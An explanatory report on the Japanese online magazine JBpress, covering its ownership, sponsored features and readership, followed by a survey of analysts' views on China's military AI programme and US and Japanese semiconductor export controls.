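# JBpress: a Japanese online magazine and its columns on China's military AI and the chip rivalry

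## What is JBpress, and who writes and reads it?

JBpress is a Japanese online magazine of commentary on politics, business, technology and world affairs. It is published by Japan Business Press Co. (日本ビジネスプレス), a Tokyo company founded in 2008. The magazine runs signed columns of opinion or analysis by outside writers, translations from the foreign press, and sponsored features. Several groups of its columnists write about China's army, economy, and contest with the United States over semiconductors.

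### Founders, editors and owner

The magazine grew out of Nikkei BP, the magazine arm of the Nikkei newspaper group. According to JBpress's advertising sheet for the last quarter of 2019, the two people then leading its editorial side had both worked at Nikkei BP (JBpress, 2019).

Satoshi Kawashima, who founded the company, earned science and engineering degrees at Waseda University and joined Nikkei BP when it was still called Nikkei McGraw-Hill. Kawashima moved to the weekly *Nikkei Business* in 1988 and stayed for twenty years, in posts that included deputy editor, Silicon Valley bureau chief, editor of the weekly's website and finally publisher. Hiroyuki Tsuruoka earned a literature degree from the University of Tokyo and worked for an electrical manufacturer and a computer maker before joining Nikkei BP, where Tsuruoka reported for and edited computer magazines, art and design magazines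 and business websites. Tsuruoka helped set up Japan Business Press in April 2008, became deputy editor of JBpress at the same time, and took over as editor in April 2015.

These were technology and business journalists who already knew how to run a magazine's website, and neither biography mentions a defence or foreign affairs desk. That background is probably part of the reason the magazine gets its security coverage from outsiders.

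The closest thing in the sheet to a reason for founding it is a pair of promises to readers, that they would learn the truth and depth behind the news and that they would follow politics and economics from a global viewpoint instead of a purely Japanese one. Those promises are a sales pitch written eleven years later, so they are weak evidence of the founders' aims in 2008. The biographies give the date of the company's founding but not of the website's launch. Tsuruoka's appointment shows only that JBpress existed as a title, or at least as a project, by April 2008.

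Tsuruoka is no longer the editor. *YouTube「JBpress 公式チャンネル」で新番組『JBpress THE INSIGHT』がスタート！最初のゲストは小島瑠璃子さん* (2026), a press release from 日本ビジネスプレス about a new video programme, names Hosoda (細田孝宏) as editor and Sugawara (菅原聡) as the company's president. It gives no date for either appointment.

The company's advertising and publicity material does not list its shareholders. It refers to a "Japan Business Press group", and a group company called Business Media Factory sells the advertising from the same floor of the same building in Tokyo's Shiodome district. Finding out whether a larger media house or investor backs the magazine would require the company's corporate filings.

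### The redesign of 2019 and its "realism"

In June 2019 the company rebuilt the site and gave it a new slogan, リアルな知性で世界に勝つ, roughly "win in the world with real intelligence". In the accompanying text, it promised to interpret the world on the basis of facts and "thorough realism", and described its core readers as "global realists", meaning business leaders and specialists.

The safer reading of "realism" in JBpress's slogan is the everyday one, putting facts before wishes. In international relations, realism is the doctrine that states compete for power and security, and that promises or shared values count for little against that. A magazine that had adopted this doctrine would have taken a position on China before its columnists wrote anything. JBpress's stated aims are less definite. The same passage names technology, global affairs and the liberal arts as the magazine's three axes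 and calls the site a medium for sparking innovation, which is language typical of a business magazine aimed at managers. The slogan doesn't show whether the columnists are realists in the stricter sense, though many may well be.

In September 2026 the company renamed its YouTube channel, formerly INNOCHAN, and gave it a tagline about having an eye that sees through change. The wording differs from 2019, but the theme is much the same, that readers should look past the day's news to the structures underneath.

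### What fills the magazine

According to the 2019 sheet, JBpress mainly published original columns by contracted writers in the United States, China, South Korea, Russia and other countries, and translated articles from foreign publications such as the *Financial Times* and *The Economist*. The site sorted its articles under five headings: news commentary, management, innovation, regional revival, and lifestyle, which covered books, art and family matters. The company also published books, including one by Hideki Kuriyama, then manager of a professional baseball team.

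JBpress is a general magazine for people in business, and Chinese military affairs are one of its subjects. The new programme, in which Hosoda and the channel's editor take turns discussing notable JBpress articles, gives a fair sample of those subjects. Its second episode covered the age barrier facing the baseball player Shohei Ohtani and the troubles of Japan's divided opposition parties.

Paid features are the third stream. In 2019 an advertiser could buy a one-page article for ¥1.9 million with a guarantee of 10,000 page views, or for ¥1.3 million with a guarantee of 6,000. A comic-strip version started at ¥1.7 million. All of these carried the label "PR" below the article, where a reader who stopped halfway would not see it. The list of past advertisers has dozens of names, mostly in information technology and finance, and includes Intel's Japanese arm and Boeing Japan. Nothing in the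 sheet connects either company to a column on chips or defence, but readers of such columns may want to know that these firms have been customers.

A sister title's price list suggests that articles funded by sponsors may not always carry a PR label. Japan Innovation Review (2023), a specialist site on corporate change within the same group, offered advertisers sponsored articles in the same format as its editorial ones. It also offered a six-month themed package for ¥8 million, with four "neutral" articles produced by the editors and two sponsored ones. The price list requires the PR label on the ordinary sponsored formats but mentions no label for the four neutral articles, which the sponsor also pays for. The suggested themes include artificial intelligence and security.

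Seminars are the other large business there. By 2023 the group had held more than 130 online seminars with about 80,000 participants, and sponsors received a list of the viewers within three working days. These are the sister title's terms, and JBpress itself may not sell the same package, but they show what the group regards as normal.

### Does a column speak for the magazine?

Articles in JBpress mostly don't express the magazine's own view. A signed column gives its writer's view, and a PR feature gives the view of whoever paid for it. A translated article gives its original author's view or, if it comes from *The Economist*, which leaves most of its articles unsigned, that paper's view. The accurate way to cite a column is therefore by its writer, as in "a retired general argues in JBpress that", because "JBpress argues that" is nearly always wrong.

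The company, however, promised news commentary with JBpress's own viewpoint and sharpness, and its editors decide which writers to contract and keep. One alarmed column about Chinese drones shows what its writer thinks, but fifty over several years, with few on the other side, would be evidence of the editors' judgment or of what readers click on. Establishing such a pattern would require counting the columns, not just citing a few memorable headlines.

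The video programme is a small exception, since the editor, Hosoda, appears in person and picks the articles. Even there, choosing a column shows that Hosoda finds it interesting, but not that Hosoda agrees with it.

### The writers on China and security

The columnists who write about China and its armed forces fall into four rough groups:

- retired officers of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, who write about doctrine, weapons and a possible war over Taiwan;
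- journalists, some with years in Beijing behind them, who follow the politics of the Communist Party;
- economists, often at research institutes, who write about growth, trade and the position of Japanese firms in China;
- former chip engineers, who write about factories, production yields and machines.

The subjects JBpress columnists write about overlap more than the columnists' backgrounds do. A column on military AI may come from someone who has commanded troops but never trained a model, and a column on export controls from someone who knows how a chip factory works but has no inside knowledge of US policymaking. It makes sense to check the writer's background before weighing the argument.

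Many people read these columns outside the JBpress site. News portals carry them, and research institutes repost those written by their own staff. JBpress also had a weekday newsletter, which went to about 100,000 registered members in March 2018. On a portal, a column appears among straight news reports, so readers may notice the JBpress name but miss the writer's. An institute's repost clearly shows the writer's employer, so it is often the better copy for establishing who holds an opinion.

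### The readers

The most detailed audience figures come from the publisher itself, which reported 60 million page views, 7.6 million unique browsers and 110,000 registered members for July 2019. Unique browsers are counted per device, so a person who reads on a phone and an office computer counts twice. Each browser averaged about eight page views that month. Members made up at most one or two in every hundred visitors.

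The sheet describes an older, male and fairly senior readership. Men made up 86% of readers, and people in their thirties, forties and fifties about 70%. Some 16% were company heads or board members. Adding department and section heads brings the total to 42%, which the publisher rounded up to "nearly half". The publisher also wrote that about 30% of readers had household incomes of ¥10 million or more, but the bands in its chart add up to 25%. The sheet gives no sample size and was meant to sell advertising, so its figures are best treated as rough.

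Some of the smaller figures are more relevant to coverage of chips and defence. Manufacturing was the largest sector, at about 16% of readers, followed by information technology at 10%. Government and public bodies accounted for about 5%. One reader in ten worked in engineering or research and development. For many of these readers, a new rule on selling machinery to China could affect next year's orders.

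JBpress was a mid-sized site compared with a large rival, the business site Toyo Keizai Online. Its publisher, 東洋経済新報社 (2020), reported 300 million page views for Toyo Keizai Online in May 2020, five times the JBpress figure. The comparison is loose because the JBpress figure is from almost a year earlier, and May 2020 fell in the first spring of the pandemic, when people were reading a lot of news. The two sites also work differently. Toyo Keizai Online has in-house reporters who write company and economic news, as well as outside columnists.

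Newer figures are available only for the company's YouTube channel and Japan Innovation Review. 日本ビジネスプレス's *JBpressのYouTubeチャンネルが「JBpress 公式チャンネル」としてリニューアル。タグラインは「変化を見抜く、目を。」* (2026) reports that the channel had about 50,000 subscribers in mid-October 2026. The channel draws on three editorial desks, so that number doesn't measure the magazine's own following. The 2023 figures for Japan Innovation Review don't measure it either, and its readers were much more concentrated in big companies. Of those readers, 28% worked for firms with 5,000 or more employees, while the largest group of JBpress readers in 2019, at 29%, worked for firms with fewer than fifty. It is unclear whether the magazine still draws 60 million page views a month.

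### Four terms

Readers need to know some terms to follow the columns on China's army and on chips. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and it answers to the party rather than to the state. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without a further human decision.

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, or require a licence to do so. 박 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that the US Commerce Department published a rule in November 2026 that also covers remote use. Under the rule, data centres outside the United States will need a licence to obtain advanced American chips if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent firms in China.

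The leading suppliers of the machines used to make semiconductors are in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. When the US government asks its allies to stop selling these machines to China, some Japanese companies lose sales.

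## What do its columnists say about China's military AI?

Searches turned up no JBpress columns on Chinese military AI to quote, so the views below are ones Japanese officers and analysts published elsewhere, not the magazine's own. They show the debate any such column would join, which is mostly about whether the PLA can build what its theorists describe.

### How intelligentized warfare is meant to work

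The PLA's own term is 智能化, "intelligentization". Intelligentized warfare is fought with AI-enabled weapons, command systems and influence operations. PLA writers present it as the last of three stages, after mechanization, which replaced foot soldiers with tanks and armoured vehicles, and "informatization", which added computers and networks. In its defence white paper of July 2019, the Chinese government wrote that the shift to informatized war was speeding up and that intelligentized war was beginning to appear.

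The best short guide in English to the PLA's thinking is *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), by a Japanese scholar. The Japanese version, *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田, 2020), traces the idea to a 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's think tank. According to the textbook, war has three ingredients: matter, energy and information. Mechanized armies won by using matter and energy to destroy people and things. If information matters too, an army that processes it faster has an edge even if its guns are no better, which is a reason to want AI.

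The theory describes a chain that starts with sensing. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that the army must collect huge amounts of battlefield data and analyse them well enough to show the situation in real time. This account comes from InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

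For command, Zhu wants algorithms to work out the best plans and AI to automate decisions as events unfold. In the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a milder approach, in which algorithms help commanders digest information and draw up their own plans. This is closer to what Iida found to be the expected norm in PLA writing, "human-machine collaborative decision making", in which AI and officers make up for each other's weaknesses. The difference matters because officers who receive a finished plan may not have thought about it as they would if they had written it with a machine's help.

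The third link is unmanned weapons. 飯田 explains that PLA writers expect AI to improve drones enough for them to do most of the fighting. People would move back from the front to decide strategy and direct campaigns. Crewed and uncrewed machines would also operate together, each making up for the other's limits.

In the last link, the battlefield is supposed to spread into a "virtual space" that includes the "cognitive domain", meaning the judgement of the enemy's political leaders and commanders. An attack there can work without destroying anything if it makes the other side misread the situation, hesitate or give up. Zhu treats this as central and expects cognitive warfare to become the basis of advanced combat power.

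Each link depends on the one before it. If the sensors are wrong or the network goes down, the machine quickly makes a plan from bad information, and the drones carry it out. Most doubts about the PLA's programme stem from this dependence.

### One analyst's change of mind

Yoshikazu Watanabe, who heads a security research institute in Japan, has assessed China's military AI programme in two articles. Both appeared in *CISTEC Journal*, a Japanese periodical on trade and security, and not in JBpress. The first, published in May 2018, has a title that translates as "The AI military revolution that China is advancing". In the second, *中国のAI軍事革命*, Watanabe (2025) looked back on the first and found the mood of that time too optimistic.

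According to this account, the PLA was too optimistic about its AI revolution in 2018. Foreign researchers came to share its optimism, and some American security officials feared that China would overtake the United States. Watanabe names Elsa Kania as one of these researchers. She is a specialist on the Chinese military, and her work was the main source for the 2018 article.

That is a little unfair to Kania's later work. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) was already guarded. Kania wrote that the Chinese military and arms industry were investing heavily in robotics and swarming, but that weapons "described or advertised" as autonomous or intelligentized had so far built on older strengths in drones and missiles. Kania also warned that their sophistication was difficult to evaluate. Readers of a column about a new Chinese "AI weapon" therefore have reason to ask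 how much of it is new and how much is an existing drone under a new name.

To measure progress, Watanabe used a timetable that two Chinese authors, Cai Mingchun and Lü Shoukun, published in February 2017.

| Stage | Planned by | What the PLA should have |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2020 | AI in existing equipment, better precision guidance, automated command, new decision aids |
| Middle | 2030 | Autonomous unmanned systems that fight jointly and alongside crewed ones, with AI throughout attack and defence |
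| Advanced | 2045 | AI management of resources across the whole government, with forces in every domain linking up quickly |

Watanabe judged that the PLA was still in the initial stage at the start of 2025, about five years after it should have finished that stage, and would struggle to reach the middle stage by 2030. Watanabe considered full intelligentized warfare very hard to achieve.

The verdict seems sensible, but it is less certain than it looks. A phrase like "AI throughout attack and defence" is too vague to measure, and an analyst more impressed by Chinese drones could use the same table to put the PLA partway into the middle stage. Cai and Lü's dates also come from one journal article, so missing them isn't the same as missing an official deadline. The judgement is also nearly two years old, and AI changes quickly, so it may be out of date.

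Watanabe's other main piece of evidence is a ranking that seems at first to count against his argument. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government set up, published it in August 2024. It ranks countries by their research in 64 critical technologies. China led in 57 of them for 2019 to 2023, up from 3 for 2003 to 2007, while the United States fell from 60 to 7.

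The ranking covers research, not weapons in service, so these startling numbers don't show that China has won. A country can lead a field of research for years before its army gets anything reliable out of it. The seven fields the United States led also included natural language processing, which produced today's chatbots and is one of the more useful fields for a headquarters that has to read reports and write plans. So Watanabe can consistently hold both that Chinese science is formidable and that the PLA is behind schedule.

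### Does the evidence support the sceptics?

Much of the case for doubting China's military AI comes from Chinese experts. Watanabe relies on *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study of their views on the technical problems from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Chinese defence specialists worry that the PLA lags behind the US military in developing and using AI. They doubt that China can build AI systems reliable enough for a high-intensity war while keeping its communications secure against cyberattack. Watanabe points out that the US military seems to face similar obstacles.

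This is good evidence because the people admitting to the problems are the ones who have to solve them, but it isn't neutral. A researcher who wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress how far behind the army is, just as a PLA writer in 2018 had a reason to sound confident. Bresnick also grants that China has invested heavily and made apparent progress, and thinks it is difficult to get a full picture of where either military stands.

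Secrecy is only one reason for the difficulty. 八塚 (2025), in *中国における「軍事の智能化」の現段階*, blames one-party rule and the army's secretive habits, but adds that the line between civilian and military use is blurred because AI is a general-purpose technology. A program that sorts satellite photographs of crops can also sort photographs of airfields. 八塚, a senior researcher at the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, therefore examines four kinds of evidence: what Chinese leaders say, what AI contracts the army and arms firms sign, how strong the country's science and talent are, and how the army has reorganized itself. Contracts are probably the most useful of these for checking a column's claims, because an army that pays for something usually wants it, whatever its theorists write.

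In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organization, single out integration as the key to the PLA's goals. That fits the chain described above, since a good targeting program is of limited use if it can't exchange data with the radar, the headquarters and the missile battery.

Taiwanese researchers Chai and Hsieh (2024) broadly agree with Watanabe on the overall balance. In *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, they expect China to stay behind the United States in military AI in the short term, partly because of American technology restrictions. But they warn that the PLA can compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or by combining existing equipment into new tactics. This warning matters more for Taiwan and Japan than the overall balance,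 because the PLA could be dangerous around Taiwan with only a few working capabilities, even without completing the 2045 programme. Zhu, writing from the Chinese side, similarly argues that fairly small investments in "unique" deterrents could bring relatively large strategic gains.

News from the summer of 2026 makes the sceptical view look a bit dated. The PLA's air force now uses an AI system to plan large strike operations, according to Gerald Mako (2026) in *中国軍「AI作戦立案」の衝撃*, an article in *Newsweek*'s Japanese edition. The system takes a few minutes to work through the decisions that such a plan requires. China made no major announcement of it. Mako, a research fellow at Cambridge's Central Asia Forum, draws on a documentary that state television broadcast in early August for the army's 99th anniversary.

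An anniversary film is publicity, and a system that performs well on camera may do worse when someone is jamming its data. Decision aids and automated command also belong to the initial stage in the 2017 timetable, so the air force could have exactly what Mako describes and still be where Watanabe placed it. But planning a large strike is one of a military staff's main jobs, so calling Chinese military AI mostly talk would now understate it. Xi Jinping also continues to push for it, telling a Politburo study session in July 2026 that the armed forces should make wider use of AI and autonomous control.

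### Taiwan, and the attack on judgement

Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force argues in *New Tech, New Concepts* that the important part of intelligentized warfare is its focus on human cognition, which few studies examine. Takagi also argues that Beijing means to use this kind of warfare to bring Taiwan under its control without a conventional war.

Takagi draws a comparison with the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that German tanks went around in 1940. The United States and its allies could still lose with the best weapons of the information age if their ideas about how to use them are outdated.

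Zhu's article supports Takagi's reading, since Zhu, a serving Chinese general, ranks cognitive warfare above physical warfare. The claim about Taiwan needs more evidence. Zhu's view shows that the idea has senior backers in the PLA, but not that anyone knows how to use AI to make 23 million people, or their president, give up. Taiwan's leaders have also had years to get used to Chinese pressure. An attempt to win without fighting could fail, leaving Beijing to choose between backing down and launching a conventional attack, in which the drones and missiles would matter after all.

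Takagi (2025) raises the opposite worry in the title of a later piece, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* The two worries are compatible, because an army can expect too much of a technology and still surprise an opponent who expects too little of it. It might even start a war it can't win because it trusted its own software, which would be bad for Japan and other nearby countries.

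### Human control and accidental war

Chinese experts share some of the fears that people outside China have about military AI. Many of the experts Watanabe describes are uneasy about using unreliable systems in a major war. They worry that a faulty system could start or escalate a war, kill civilians, or fire on its own side.

Watanabe's opening argument presents these fears as obstacles that may keep the PLA from reaching its goal. That is fair, but it treats AI as a race in which China's problems benefit its rivals. An accidental war over Taiwan would hurt Japan too. The same facts could support the argument that Chinese and foreign officers share an interest in keeping some decisions slow.

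Mako asks whether people will keep control or end up merely approving what the machine proposes. This can happen without anyone deciding to remove the human. Suppose a system produces a strike plan in three minutes and a careful officer needs two hours to check it. If the enemy has a similar system, the two-hour delay seems to give them an advantage, so the check gets shorter. The officer still signs the order, and on paper a human is still in charge. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't cover this case because a human did make a decision, even if it involved little judgment.

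Nuclear weapons make the problem worse. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers afraid that American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. A missile force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive one. A government that stops believing enough of its missiles would survive has reasons to build more, or to plan on launching them early in a crisis, before it is sure what is happening.

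If the Chinese researchers mean what they write, some American progress in AI makes a nuclear crisis in the region more likely to go wrong. Readers who know the story only as a race will miss this risk, because in a race American progress is reassuring for Japan, an American ally. No one knows how much the progress adds to the risk, since the studies show what researchers fear and not what China's leaders would do.

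### What should Japan do about it?

In August 2026 the Japanese Cabinet adopted a 598-page defence paper that again named China as the country's biggest strategic challenge. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japan says combat drones key to adapting to new warfare* that the paper's main message is that Japan must adapt to the drones and AI that armies have used in Ukraine and the Middle East, and strengthen its defence industry. Japan has also begun to deploy long-range cruise missiles to deter China.

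This is a sensible response to the PLA's unmanned weapons, the third link in its chain. It responds less clearly to Takagi's warning that good equipment won't help an army that has misunderstood the kind of war it is in. Acting on that warning would mean working on things other than weapons, such as preparing ministers to make decisions while someone is feeding them false information.

The timetable also matters for Japan's budget. If Watanabe is right that the PLA will struggle to reach the middle stage by 2030, Japan has some years to test drones before buying them in large numbers. If Chai and Hsieh are right that a few narrow successes would be enough, it has less time than the 2030 date suggests. It seems safer to plan for the second case, because Japan may not get another chance if it prepares too late, whereas preparing too early would waste money.

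## What do its columnists say about the chip rivalry and export controls?

No JBpress column on chips or export controls turned up either. The closest match is a column about Japanese companies in China, which have a lot to lose if the dispute over technology spreads. The other writers in this section published in newspapers or through think tanks and trade bodies.

### A JBpress column on the China market

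In his column of 18 April 2024, Kiyoyuki Seguchi argues that the Japanese media give too gloomy a picture of doing business in China. His employer, the Canon Institute for Global Studies (キヤノングローバル戦略研究所), reprinted the column in its newsletter, *CIGS Highlight Vol.133* (2024).

The column is about the Japanese chamber of commerce in China, which takes Japanese firms' complaints to the Chinese government. Until April 2023, five big trading houses took turns chairing it for a year each. The chamber then gave the post to a Panasonic executive for several years, and in September it began a quarterly survey of members. The second survey went to about 8,000 firms and received 1,713 valid responses, far more than the American and European chambers get. About 54% of firms were satisfied or very satisfied with the business environment, and 78% said China treated them at least as well as Chinese firms.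 Seguchi complains that the press ignored these figures and reported only that about half the firms were reluctant to invest more and 15% were keen to do so.

The complaint is partly fair, but the press may have picked the more useful numbers. About four in five firms didn't answer the survey, and firms that had already left China couldn't be surveyed. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that a company can be content with its existing factory and still not want a second one. Seguchi expected Japanese investment to grow if Chinese officials acted on the requests in the survey, but with only 15% of firms keen to expand, that growth was likely to be slow.

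The column never mentions semiconductors, so it doesn't show a view on export controls, but it does show Japan's awkward position. Seguchi wrote that China's economy was in its worst state since 1990 and that Beijing was courting foreign investors harder than ever. The Japanese government began to restrict sales of chipmaking machines in the same year that the chamber was winning better access to Chinese officials.

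### How the controls should work

The current US export controls began with the rules of 7 October 2022. According to 伊藤 (2022), in *米国の対中国輸出管理強化について*, the rules were meant to keep China from getting the advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers used for its military's AI. 伊藤, a lawyer in Washington, was briefing Japan's association of chip equipment makers. The US government was particularly worried about China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which lets the army use what private companies develop.

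The controls work at two levels, one of which is the finished chip. Training a large AI model means splitting a calculation among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their results. The 2022 rules therefore covered chips that reached two thresholds, one for how fast they calculate and one for how fast they exchange data with other chips. A developer without such chips can still train a model by using more of the slower ones, but this takes longer, uses more electricity and leaves less capacity for experiments, many of which fail.

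Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon found a way to keep selling to China under these rules. Its A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit, so it sold China a version called the A800 that exchanged data at 400. The US government revised the rules in October 2023. 鈴木 explains in *半導体、分断の先を見据えて* that the revision barred products tuned to fall just under the limits and closed routes through third countries.

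The other level is the factory. If China can't buy the best chips, it will try to make them, so the rules also restrict the machines, parts and skilled people that an advanced chip factory needs. This is how American law reaches Japanese companies. 中野 (2023), in *中国向け半導体製造関連規制強化*, lists three kinds of goods that need American permission even when they go from one foreign country to another:

- goods of American origin;
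- foreign goods with more than a set share of American content;
- certain foreign goods made with American technology.

Export controls can still affect a Japanese machine that falls into none of these categories. *米国が著しく強化した対中輸出規制についての補足的 QA 風解説* (2022), an exporters' guide published by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, warned that if a Chinese factory uses the machine for advanced chips and an American-made part in it breaks, the supplier can't send a replacement. It also warned that an American employee of the Japanese firm can't take part in exporting, installing, running or maintaining the machine. Chipmaking machines need constant servicing, so a ban on spare parts and engineers can eventually stop a machine that the factory bought legally.

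### How China gets computing power anyway

The simplest way to avoid an export control is to buy before it starts. The Japanese government announced its own rules on 31 March 2023 and enforced them from 23 July, which gave Chinese factories almost four months to bring orders forward. Early buying probably weakens controls on machines more than controls on chips, because a machine for etching silicon can work for many years, while stockpiled chips lose value as better ones appear.

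Some chips also go to China with American permission. 東洋経済オンライン's *エヌビディア騒動で米議会が対中半導体輸出実績を公表､申請数340万個に対し許可数はわずか88万個弱* (2026) reports figures that the US Congress released in November 2026. Exporters applied to send 3.4 million chips to China and got approval for just under 880,000, or about one in four. The headline uses the word "only" for the number approved, but someone who thought the chips were a danger to Japan might consider it a lot.

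Smuggling is harder to measure. *엔비디어 사태 후폭풍...美中 '반도체 vs 희토류' 전쟁 재점화?* (정, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia chips had reached China through an American partner and distributors in Southeast Asia. The traders used affiliates and foreign subsidiaries that weren't on the American blacklist. In one year, the companies involved imported goods from the United States with a declared value of $4.6 billion, but that total covers all of those imports, so the smuggled part could be much smaller.

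Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News (2026) reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. His admission is more credible because Nvidia has a strong reason to play the problem down. Huang also said that the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The testimony therefore supports the claim that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much is smuggled or that Nvidia took part.

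Commerce Department officials have responded by putting more firms on the control list. 東洋経済オンライン's *なお続くエヌビディア･フアン氏不倫の余波､米商務省がメガスピード関連企業を輸出規制対象に追加* (2026) reported that in late 2026 they added companies connected with Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian business, including some with links to the Chinese internet company Alibaba. The weakness of a list is that a trader can set up a new company faster than officials can investigate the old one.

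Chinese firms can avoid importing chips by renting computing power abroad. An engineer in China can log in to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there. *The New York Times* found that Aivres, a Chinese-owned company in the United States, exported $5.6 billion of advanced equipment to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, as 轉角國際 udn Global (2026) recounts in *中國AI企業如何在東南亞「開外掛」？*. Chinese firms could then use that equipment from home. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that 정 cites, estimates that overseas data centres will supply about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

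The American rule on remote use, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. It covers Chinese companies and those headquartered in Macau or other restricted countries, according to *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). 정 adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. If they fail, they may not be able to buy more advanced chips. The US government also tightened licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

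The rule seems to have had an effect within days. 今泉 (2026), in *米国のリモートアクセス規制で顧客を失ったアジアのAIデータセンターのNVIDIA半導体がマーケットで売られ始めた*, cites a CNBC report that sellers were looking for buyers for thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, apparently meant for overseas data centres with Chinese tenants. The report relies on two anonymous sources and the president of a marketplace for such chips, who benefits from news that chips are for sale. 今泉 thinks the sales are small relative to a market that is short of AI chips, but the search for new buyers suggests that the sellers don't expect the old ones to return soon.

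The last route is to make the chips in China. 정 quotes IDC, a market research firm, which put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips at 34% in the first half of 2026. IDC expected total AI chip shipments in China to grow by 19% over the year, and shipments of graphics processors, the type Nvidia sells, to fall by 9%. Huawei and other Chinese makers supply most of the difference.

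TechNode (2026) reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Live traffic means answering users' questions with a finished model. This work is easier to spread over weaker chips than training is, because each question needs only a few chips and they don't hold up thousands of others. DeepSeek's statement is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can run a popular service, but weaker evidence that they can replace Nvidia's for training. Huawei's chips can still help training indirectly, because every Nvidia chip they replace in answering questions is free for training.

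### Japan's own controls

Japan restricts exports of chipmaking machines under its own law. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* translates the trade ministry's documents of 23 May 2023, which specify the machines by the technology they use or the performance they reach. Exporters need a licence for any machine on the list.

The list covered 23 types of equipment, and about ten Japanese companies would need licences, including Tokyo Electron, the country's leading maker of such machines. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* noted that the list was broader than expected. The machines clean silicon wafers, lay down thin films, heat-treat them, print circuits, etch them and test the result. A factory needs all these steps, so a shortage of equipment for one can delay the whole production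 line. This gives Japan real influence over China's plans even though Japanese firms make few of the world's most advanced chips.

The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that the move wasn't a ban and wasn't coordinated with the United States. It wasn't a ban, since officials can grant a licence. But the claim about coordination is hard to take literally, because the US government had lobbied for months and Japan had agreed in principle to join. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* also describes a partnership through which the two countries' trade officials were working together on these controls.

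The denial makes more sense as diplomacy. The US government's October 2022 announcement mentioned China twenty times, The Japan Times (2023) reported, while Japan chose rules that apply to every destination. Some officials in Tokyo worried that the combative American approach would needlessly provoke Beijing and make it harder for the allies to work together. A rule that names no country gives Beijing less to object to and lets Tokyo decide quietly, one licence at a time, how strict to be. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily tell how strict Tokyo is being.

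In January 2025 Japan's government went further and proposed tighter export controls on testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and some chips. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) translates the proposal.

### Should Japan go along with the United States?

*Consider Regulations in Coordination with the US Regarding Semiconductor Exports to China* (2022), published in the conservative daily Sankei Shimbun at the end of that year, makes the case for close cooperation. The best reason for it is the practical one that controls on machines work only if all the countries that make them take part. If the United States stops selling a machine and a Japanese firm sells a similar one, China still gets its factory, the American supplier loses the order, and nobody is safer.

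Chinese observers have warned that export controls will cost Japan money. 汪 (2023), a scholar at Peking University, predicted huge losses for Japanese makers of chip equipment and materials, and saw a growing divide between Japanese business and its government over the policy. The warning has some merit, because losing an order in China cuts a company's research budget as well as its profit. But a licence requirement costs a firm nothing when the ministry approves the sale, and Chinese factories that make older chips are still buying. A scholar at Peking University is also not a neutral source of advice on whether Japan should keep selling to China.

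Another objection is that the controls target the wrong chips. Most military equipment contains few or no advanced chips, according to a presentation from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). It relies on older, tougher types that many ordinary factories can make. An army that needs only a few advanced chips and doesn't care about the price could even have them made slowly without the big machines that the controls restrict. On this view, the controls hurt trade in phones and servers but don't affect missiles.

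川瀬, a law professor at Sophia University, accepts in *経済安全保障の時間枠組みとWTO安全保障例外* (2024) that armed forces buy a tiny part of the world's chips, since all government demand together comes to about 2%. But 川瀬 argues that chips matter strategically because of the AI they make possible, and that a country with weaker AI would struggle against drones controlled by an enemy's AI. This seems the stronger argument, because AI on that scale needs thousands of advanced chips, and a handful made by hand would not be enough. However, it depends on armies being able to use such AI well, which the PLA's own experts doubt.

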